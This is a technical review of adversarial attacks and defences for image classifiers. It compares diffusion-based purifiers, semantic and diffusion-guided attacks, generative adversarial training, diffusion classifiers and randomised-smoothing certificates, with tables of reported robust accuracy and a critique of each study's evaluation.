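NADD's reported robust accuracy on ImageNet is 44.2% under AutoAttack (l∞, 4/255), about two percentage points above the previous best. NADD purifies one image in 1.08 seconds, compared with 4.13 for DiffPure and 47 for Lee and Kim's multi-step purifier. Its short chain also lets an evaluator compute full gradients, an advantage over older purifiers.

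The ranking is less certain. Nguyen and colleagues took the figures for competing defences from the original papers, where attacks were often too weak, so NADD may have been tested against stronger attacks than the defences it outperformed. On the other hand, AutoAttack was clearly weaker than PGD with EOT against DiffPure, and because NADD is also random, AutoAttack may be too weak against it as well. A lead of two points is small compared with the 10 to 19 points that DiffPure lost on ImageNet when Du and colleagues used exact gradients.

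### One attack against many purifiers

In all these tests, the attacker knows the exact purifier. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Hanrui Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a transfer attack to test whether keeping the purifier secret, or switching between several at random, makes a defender safer. The attacker has a single public purifier, which adds 150 steps of noise and removes it in three denoising steps. The researchers used PGD with EOT to make images that fool a ResNet-50 behind this purifier, then put other purifiers in front of the same ResNet-50.

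They tested two blurring filters, JPEG compression and five diffusion purifiers, including DiffPure, as defences. On 500 ImageNet-type photographs that every system had classified correctly, the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average with an l∞ limit of 4/255. They chose this small limit because a perturbation of 16/255 can degrade a picture so much that many models misclassify it, even if the perturbation doesn't exploit anything the models share.

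To look for a common cause, they added random noise patterns to images and recorded which parts of each purifier's output still changed. The sensitive parts overlapped between purifiers, including the filters and JPEG, and the purifiers differed mainly in how many parts they smoothed over. A strong purifier leaves few places where a perturbation can survive, and perturbations in those places tend to survive other purifiers too.

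The 80.4% is for an attacker who knows the classifier but not the purifier. Wang and colleagues argue that the shared classifier can't explain the result by itself, because images made against weak purifiers transferred poorly to strong ones. That is a fair argument, but their experiment doesn't cover a defender who hides both the classifier and the purifier. The figure also averages over three very simple defences and five diffusion purifiers, so it doesn't measure how well DiffPure or any other single purifier resists the attack. Switching randomly between purifiers does look unpromising, since an image that gets past one will often get past the next.

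## Defences against semantic changes

A purifier removes whatever makes an image unnatural by moving the image towards the image manifold. A semantic adversarial example may already lie on that manifold, in which case the purifier will barely change it, and a classifier that gets the example wrong will probably get the purified version wrong too. This suggests that purification can't help against semantic adversarial examples.

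This only works if the image looks natural to the purifier as well as to people, if the purifier leaves natural images almost unchanged, and if the classifier also gets the slightly changed image wrong. The last two conditions may not hold. Du and colleagues found that purifying an unattacked photograph can make the classifier get it wrong. The same disturbance could correct a wrong answer if a small change to the image is enough to reverse it. Many attacks produce such images because they stop as soon as the classifier makes a mistake.

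### How natural the adversarial images are

An attack guided by an ordinary classifier's gradient can produce an image that looks right to people but contains fine patterns not found in real photographs. Zeyu Dai and colleagues tested four attacks, including their own SemDiff, against simple defences that reveal some of these patterns. The table gives the attacks' success rates on ImageNet with ResNet-50 as the target.

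| Attack | No defence | JPEG compression | Feature squeezing | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiff | 99.1% | 50.1% | 60.5% | 55.1% |
| AdvDiffuser | 97.9% | 52.4% | 58.3% | 54.8% |
| Song and colleagues' GAN attack, with BigGAN | 94.7% | 65.8% | 70.6% | 52.3% |
| SemDiff | 98.8% | 71.3% | 81.4% | 56.2% |

JPEG compression stopped about half of the images from AdvDiff and AdvDiffuser. Since compression discards fine detail but can't repaint an object, much of what fooled the classifier must have been in that detail. SemDiff was affected less, as expected of an attack on attributes, but it still lost more than a quarter of its successes. Its attribute edits were also trained to fool the target classifier, and part of their effect was evidently fragile.

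Feature squeezing reduces the number of colours and smooths the image, then flags the image if the classifier's output changes too much. The detector, a separate network trained on images from all four attacks, caught over 40% of them. It couldn't do this reliably if the images were indistinguishable from natural ones. But all four attacks start from generated pictures, so the detector may have learned to recognise a generator's output rather than an attack. The comparison also gives no false-alarm rate, and none of the attacks was designed to evade these defences.

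While building an attack, Wang and Cullina found that such changes can be fragile (*Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models*). Their method, AdvDiffEdit, uses only whether the classifier's answer is wrong. It adds noise to a photograph's compressed grid, trying up to 50 random draws until the one-step estimate of the clean image fools the classifier. It then runs the remaining denoising steps. They report that these steps can "purify" the change, so that the classifier labels the finished picture correctly again.

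They explain this with a margin m, which one can take as the distance by which an image lies inside the region of wrong answers, negative if it lies outside. If denoising from noise level t can alter the margin by at most Δ(t), then

m(finished image) ≥ m(one-step estimate) − Δ(t)

An estimate 3 units inside the region survives if denoising can move it by at most 2, but may not survive if denoising can move it by 5. (As printed, Wang and Cullina's m is an ordinary distance, which can't be negative. That would make the result trivial, so the argument needs a signed distance.) Wang and Cullina assume that Δ(t) shrinks as the noise falls, because fewer steps remain. AdvDiffEdit therefore starts looking for a mistake at 30% of the noise schedule, where mistakes are easier to find. If denoising undoes the mistake, the method tries again with less noise, down to 20%.

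Wang and Cullina's finished images still fool the classifier after being denoised from more noise than DiffPure normally adds. But the attacker selected that noise, and a defender would draw new noise. Wang and Cullina say their images remain largely effective against common preprocessing defences and adversarially trained models. Their method also treats any random preprocessing as part of the classifier, so in principle it could directly attack a classifier that uses purification, though it would need more queries.

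### Semantic attacks against DiffPure

Huang and Tang ran each attack on an unprotected Inception-v3 network, then placed DiffPure in front of the network. They report the drop in attack success, and the last column is calculated from that drop by subtraction.

| Attack | What it changes | Success without purifier | Success after DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Pixels | 94.2% | 43.0% |
| S²I-FGSM | Pixels | 93.1% | 61.5% |
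| cAdv | Colours | 83.3% | 40.0% |
| Natural Color Fool | Colours | 86.3% | 52.5% |
| Jianqi Chen and colleagues' DiffAttack | A photograph, through a diffusion model | 88.5% | 54.4% |
| AdvDiffuser | A photograph, through a diffusion model | 89.1% | 55.7% |
| AdvDiff | A new image, through guidance | 91.4% | 71.0% |
| ScoreAdv | A photograph, through guidance | 93.4% | 74.7% |

AdvDiff and ScoreAdv lost the least, which supports the argument against purification, but the rest of the table fits that argument poorly. Colour changes are among the easiest to describe, yet cAdv lost 43 percentage points, almost as many as PGD. S²I-FGSM, a pixel attack that varies the image's frequency content while computing its gradients, survived better than both colour attacks and two of the diffusion attacks. A viewer's ability to name the change is evidently a poor predictor of whether the attack survives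 purification.

These figures also don't directly measure the classifier's accuracy. Huang and Tang target a particular wrong class, so their attack fails if purification changes the classifier's answer to a different wrong class. The last column is also not a worst case for any of the attacks, because the attacker didn't know about the purifier. An adaptive attacker would compute the guiding gradient through the purifier and classifier together.

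### Why Diff-PGD resists purification

Xue and colleagues built this kind of knowledge into Diff-PGD, which uses the same noise-and-denoise step as the DiffPure defence. They attacked a ResNet-50 with a perturbation limit of 16/255, then tested the images on several networks, each behind a diffusion purifier. The table covers both of the attack's outputs, the clipped image and the denoised one.

| Network behind the purifier | PGD | Diff-PGD, clipped image | Diff-PGD, denoised image |
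|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the one attacked) | 35% | 88% | 72% |
| ResNet-101 | 18% | 38% | 36% |
| ResNet-18 | 26% | 36% | 37% |
| WideResNet-50 | 20% | 32% | 36% |
| WideResNet-101 | 17% | 28% | 36% |

Diff-PGD's advantage over PGD may come from the way the attack was designed to account for the defence, since it optimised the clipped image to fool the classifier after denoising. This is a simpler explanation than the one Xue and colleagues give, which is that Diff-PGD's changes stay within the distribution of natural images, so a purifier is less likely to remove them. Naturalness can't explain why the clipped image did better than the denoised one on the network under attack, because they describe the clipped image as the noisier of the two.

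On the other networks the two versions did about equally well, or the denoised one did better, so naturalness may help with transfer. An attack can resist purification without being semantic, and this experiment provides little evidence about semantic changes. The clipped image differs from its photograph by at most 16 brightness levels, and a viewer could rarely name any change in it.

### Super-resolution purification

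*Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a purifier meant to handle unrestricted attacks as well as small perturbations. It blurs the image, then restores the detail with a diffusion model trained for super-resolution, which means turning a low-quality image into a sharp one. Xuelong Dai, the lead author, also led the work on AdvDiff.

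The purifier's blur replaces each colour value with the average of its neighbours. On ImageNet, it averages the 14 surrounding values in a block three pixels high and five wide. If an attacker has moved each value up or down by 8 at random, the average of 14 such changes typically has a size of 8/√14, or about 2. If the attacker has raised a whole area by 8, every average in that area also rises by 8. The blur therefore suppresses speckle but does not remove soft shading or the new colour of a recoloured car.

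The super-resolution model, ResShift, then sharpens the blurred image in 15 steps. It was trained on pairs of clean and degraded pictures, so it fills in detail typical of clean ones. Xuelong Dai and colleagues argue from DiffPure's theorem that starting at full noise is better than starting partway, because clean and attacked images are hardest to tell apart at full noise. But their model also receives the blurred image as input throughout, including any part of the attack that survived the blur, so the theorem alone doesn't show that starting at full noise is better.

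The purifier was tested on two kinds of image with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. AdvDiff generates new images, so its baseline is the classifier's accuracy on images generated without an attack. DiffAttack edits existing images, so its baseline is the accuracy on real photographs.

| Purifier | Generated, no attack | AdvDiff | Photographs, no attack | DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 91.5% | 24.8% | 68.2% | 59.2% |
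| GDMP | 92.3% | 26.7% | 69.5% | 62.3% |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 91.8% | 25.3% | 70.7% | 61.6% |
| MimicDiffusion | 92.5% | 25.4% | 66.9% | 60.2% |
| Blur and super-resolution | 97.8% | 42.2% | 75.3% | 65.5% |
| The same, fine-tuned | 97.6% | 43.1% | 74.9% | 66.4% |

The difference between the two attacks matters more than the new purifier's lead. Even the older purifiers brought accuracy on DiffAttack's edits to within 10 percentage points of the baseline, so purification can help against diffusion-based attacks. But the same purifiers left about three quarters of AdvDiff's images misclassified. Xuelong Dai and colleagues point out that DiffAttack starts from real photographs and behaves more like a perturbation. AdvDiff's images come from a generator like the one in the purifier, so the purifier is unlikely to change them much. Some of these images may also show a class other than the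 intended one, in which case a purifier should not restore the intended label.

The new purifier's gain of about 15 points on AdvDiff is consistent with the JPEG result, because blurring affects the same fine detail as JPEG compression. The purifier's designers acknowledge that it is still weaker against unrestricted attacks than against perturbations, and they recommend using the purified images mainly to detect attacks. Both unrestricted tests used images made without knowledge of the purifier.

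For norm-bounded perturbations they did run adaptive attacks, but these had a serious flaw. Their code overwrites the image in place while blurring it, which stops gradients from passing through, so they gave the attacker gradients for the super-resolution model alone. They present this as an advantage of the defence, but an attacker could simply rewrite the blurring step, because an average is easy to differentiate (each of the 14 neighbours contributes 1/14). The reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 80.9% under PGD with EOT and 82.0% under AutoAttack. PGD with EOT is much stronger than AutoAttack against DiffPure, so the small difference here probably reflects the missing gradient.

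### Training on generated adversarial examples

A defender can change the classifier instead of its input. Ordinary adversarial training is a poor defence against semantic changes because it covers only small perturbations. In the *SCOOTER* study, Natural Color Fool succeeded on most photographs against an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Zeyu Dai and colleagues report a success rate of 64.9% for SemDiff against an adversarially trained network, and Huang and Tang report 57.6% and 48.1% for ScoreAdv against two such networks. These three figures overstate how well the attacks would work against good adversarial training, because the networks date from 2017 and 2018 and were trained on weak attacks. Even PGD fooled Huang and Tang's two networks 30.8% and 19.0% of the time.

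In *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021) train a classifier on the output of their StyleGAN attack. Each round uses equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. They vary the examples by altering different groups of StyleGAN's layers separately, and avoid unrealistic ones by keeping only images that fool the classifier within 10 updates. As the classifier improves, the attack has to find new mistakes.

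The next table compares this with training on other attacks, using accuracy on LSUN scenes. Spatial attacks bend the image slightly, and perceptual attacks limit a learned distance from the original image, such as LPIPS.

| Trained on | No attack | StyleGAN attack | PGD | Spatial | Recolouring | Perceptual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN attack | 89.5% | 78.4% | 39.4% | 47.8% | 52.3% | 28.9% |
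| PGD | 81.2% | 6.3% | 56.7% | 5.1% | 37.9% | 2.8% |
| Spatial | 76.3% | 5.4% | 3.1% | 66.0% | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| Recolouring | 88.6% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 0.4% | 60.7% | 1.7% |
| Perceptual | 72.4% | 18.3% | 40.1% | 46.3% | 42.5% | 30.1% |

Training on PGD, spatial or recolouring attacks gave almost no protection against the StyleGAN attack, while training on the StyleGAN attack gave some protection against every attack. Perceptual training did nearly as well as StyleGAN training on the three attacks that neither had trained on (43.0% average accuracy, compared with 46.5%). The gap was much larger without an attack, with StyleGAN training 17 points more accurate.

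It even did slightly better than ordinary training, which reached 88.9%. Gains on faces and CIFAR-10 were similar, about half a point each. Poursaeed and colleagues also trained a classifier on LSUN to tell cars from cats and tested it on ImageNet, where accuracy rose from 91.4% to 92.0%. Gains this small could come from chance differences between training runs, and the tables don't report that variation. But the absence of a loss is notable, because adversarial training on perturbations usually lowers accuracy by several points.

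When Poursaeed and colleagues trained on images from Song and colleagues' older GAN attack, accuracy on clean images fell by 1.1 to 1.4 points on the three datasets. They attribute the drop to poor image quality, but wrong labels may also explain it. Crowd workers had rejected the intended label much more often for the older attack's digits than for the StyleGAN images, so the classifier probably learned more wrong labels from the older attack.

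The same risk applies to StyleGAN's coarse layers. In earlier work that trained on StyleGAN images, Sven Gowal and colleagues altered only fine features because coarse ones might affect the label. Poursaeed and colleagues disagree, saying that coarse style changes don't alter gender, for example. But their attack had made some women's faces look more masculine, so the concern seems justified for gender classification.

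It is also unclear how hard the 78.4% test was. An attack that continues until the classifier is wrong would give 0% by definition, so the test images must have come either from an attack with a limited number of updates or from an attack on the original classifier, which would not be adaptive.

### Training on ordinary diffusion images

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Zekai Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a diffusion model to generate millions of extra labelled training images. Adversarial training then adds PGD-style perturbations to these images as usual. This raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 70.7% (l∞, 8/255), at the time the best result on RobustBench, the standard leaderboard for adversarially robust networks.

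Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% on the leaderboard in 2024 with larger networks and more generated data. They predicted that further scaling would level off near 90% rather than 100%. A small test with people suggested that human accuracy on such images levels off there too, because some perturbations within the limit spoil the image.

None of this measures robustness to semantic changes. The generated images add variety, which may help, but the attack used in training still changes each colour value by at most 8.

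### Are semantic errors just generalisation errors?

Stutz and colleagues view on-manifold errors as failures of generalisation, which gives a reason to expect this variety to help. Let E be the set of natural images that the classifier gets wrong. The test error estimates the probability that a randomly drawn image is in E, while an on-manifold attack searches for a member of E near a given image. If E had probability zero, there would be essentially no errors for the attack to find.

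In their experiments, classifiers with better test accuracy were also more robust to adversarial examples on the manifold, whereas robustness to ordinary pixel attacks was largely independent of test accuracy. This suggests that training with more data, realistic augmentation and on-manifold adversarial examples should improve both accuracy and robustness to semantic changes. The results of Poursaeed and colleagues fit this, although their gains in clean accuracy are very small.

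But a low error rate doesn't ensure that an attacker will fail. Suppose an attacker can try 5,000 natural variations of a photograph, and the classifier independently gets each one wrong with a probability of 0.1%. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. To reduce this to about 5%, the error rate would have to be a hundred times lower, at 0.001%. The example is only illustrative, because real variations of one image aren't independent and a gradient search is much more efficient than random trials, but it shows how an accurate classifier can be easy to attack even if every adversarial example is a generalisation error.

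The claim also depends on which distribution is meant. Recognisable pictures such as the purple frog have almost no probability under the distribution that produced the training photographs, so a classifier with perfect accuracy on that distribution could still misclassify them. The generator used to approximate the manifold also omits some natural images, so training on its output can't cover them, and it produces some images with the wrong label.

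### Classifying with the diffusion model itself

A diffusion model with a label input can act as a classifier. The method adds noise to the image and asks the model to predict that noise once for each possible label. The label that gives the best prediction wins:

predicted label = the y that minimises the average over t and e of [ wₜ · ‖e − ê(xₜ, t, y)‖² ]

With suitable weights wₜ, this average is, up to a constant, an upper bound on −log p(x | y), the negative log-likelihood of the image under label y. If all labels are equally common and the bound is tight, Bayes' rule implies that the label with the lower of two averages is more probable by a factor of e raised to their difference. For example, averages of 412 for "cat" and 415 for "dog" would make "cat" e³ ≈ 20 times as probable as "dog".

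In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Huanran Chen and colleagues (2023) first adjust the image to make it more probable under a diffusion model, then classify it with the same model. They reported 75.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under adaptive attacks (l∞, 8/255), without adversarial training. The main drawback is the amount of computation, since the model must make separate predictions for each label at many noise levels. With 100 noise draws, ten classes take 1,000 network passes per image, and ImageNet's thousand classes would take 100,000.

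Generative classifiers may also cope better with semantic changes. An ordinary classifier can rely on any feature that separates the classes, such as blue water around a fish, while a generative one has to model the whole picture. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, tested classifiers built from text-to-image models on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The one based on Google's Imagen classified them by shape 99% of the time, which is closer to how people behave than to how ordinary networks do. Relying on shape should help against recolouring and changes of texture.

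However, it isn't a test under attack. An image from AdvDiff would probably not fool a classifier built from the same diffusion model, because sampling followed that model's score for the correct label. An attacker who knew about the defence would instead guide the sampling with the diffusion classifier's gradient.

### Certificates from denoising and smoothing

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter introduced in 2019, gives a guarantee that no later attack can overturn. If the most common answer over the noisy copies of an image has a probability of at least p, and the noise has standard deviation σ, no change with an l2 length below

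R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and p = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16.

Randomised smoothing works only if the classifier can recognise very noisy images. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, put a ready-made diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier to remove the noise. They pick the step t at which the diffusion model's noise matches the smoothing noise level σ and use the model's one-step estimate of the clean image, so each noisy copy needs only one denoising pass. The method certified that 71% of ImageNet test images would be classified correctly under any change with an l2 norm of up to 0.5. The later DensePure runs the whole sampler several times and takes a majority vote, which can increase the certified radius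 but takes much more computation.

A radius of 0.5 is much smaller than most semantic changes. An ImageNet picture of 224×224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, so a change of length 0.5 spread evenly over the picture moves each value by a third of a brightness level. If a red car fills a tenth of the picture and an attacker repaints it blue, changing the red and blue values of about 5,000 pixels by 160 levels each, the change has a length of about 63.

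Stronger noise can't make the certified radius large enough to cover the repainted car. With 100,000 noisy copies and the usual 99.9% confidence, the largest certifiable radius is about 3.8σ, even if the classifier gives every copy the same label. The repainted car would therefore require a σ of about 16, which is 16 times the range from black to white, and no classifier could recognise anything under that much noise.

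The certificate does not cover images beyond its radius, so the classifier may or may not still recognise the blue car. A certified label can also be wrong, because the certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same within the radius. If the classifier labels the blue car a fish, smoothing can certify "fish" for every image close to it.

This is why semantic attacks on smoothed classifiers don't contradict the theory. In Huang and Tang's tests, ScoreAdv succeeded 73.8% of the time against randomised smoothing, compared with 36.7% for PGD. Poursaeed and colleagues also fooled a smoothed classifier with their StyleGAN images. They seem to have made these images against a different, unsmoothed network, so an adaptive attack might succeed more often.

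A defender can certify some semantic changes by adding the random noise to a parameter of the change rather than to the pixels. Linyi Li and colleagues did this in *TSS* (2021) and certified about 30% accuracy on ImageNet for rotations of up to 30 degrees. The method needs a formula for the change and a limit on its parameter, so it can cover rotation and brightness but not a category as broad as "any change that leaves this a car".
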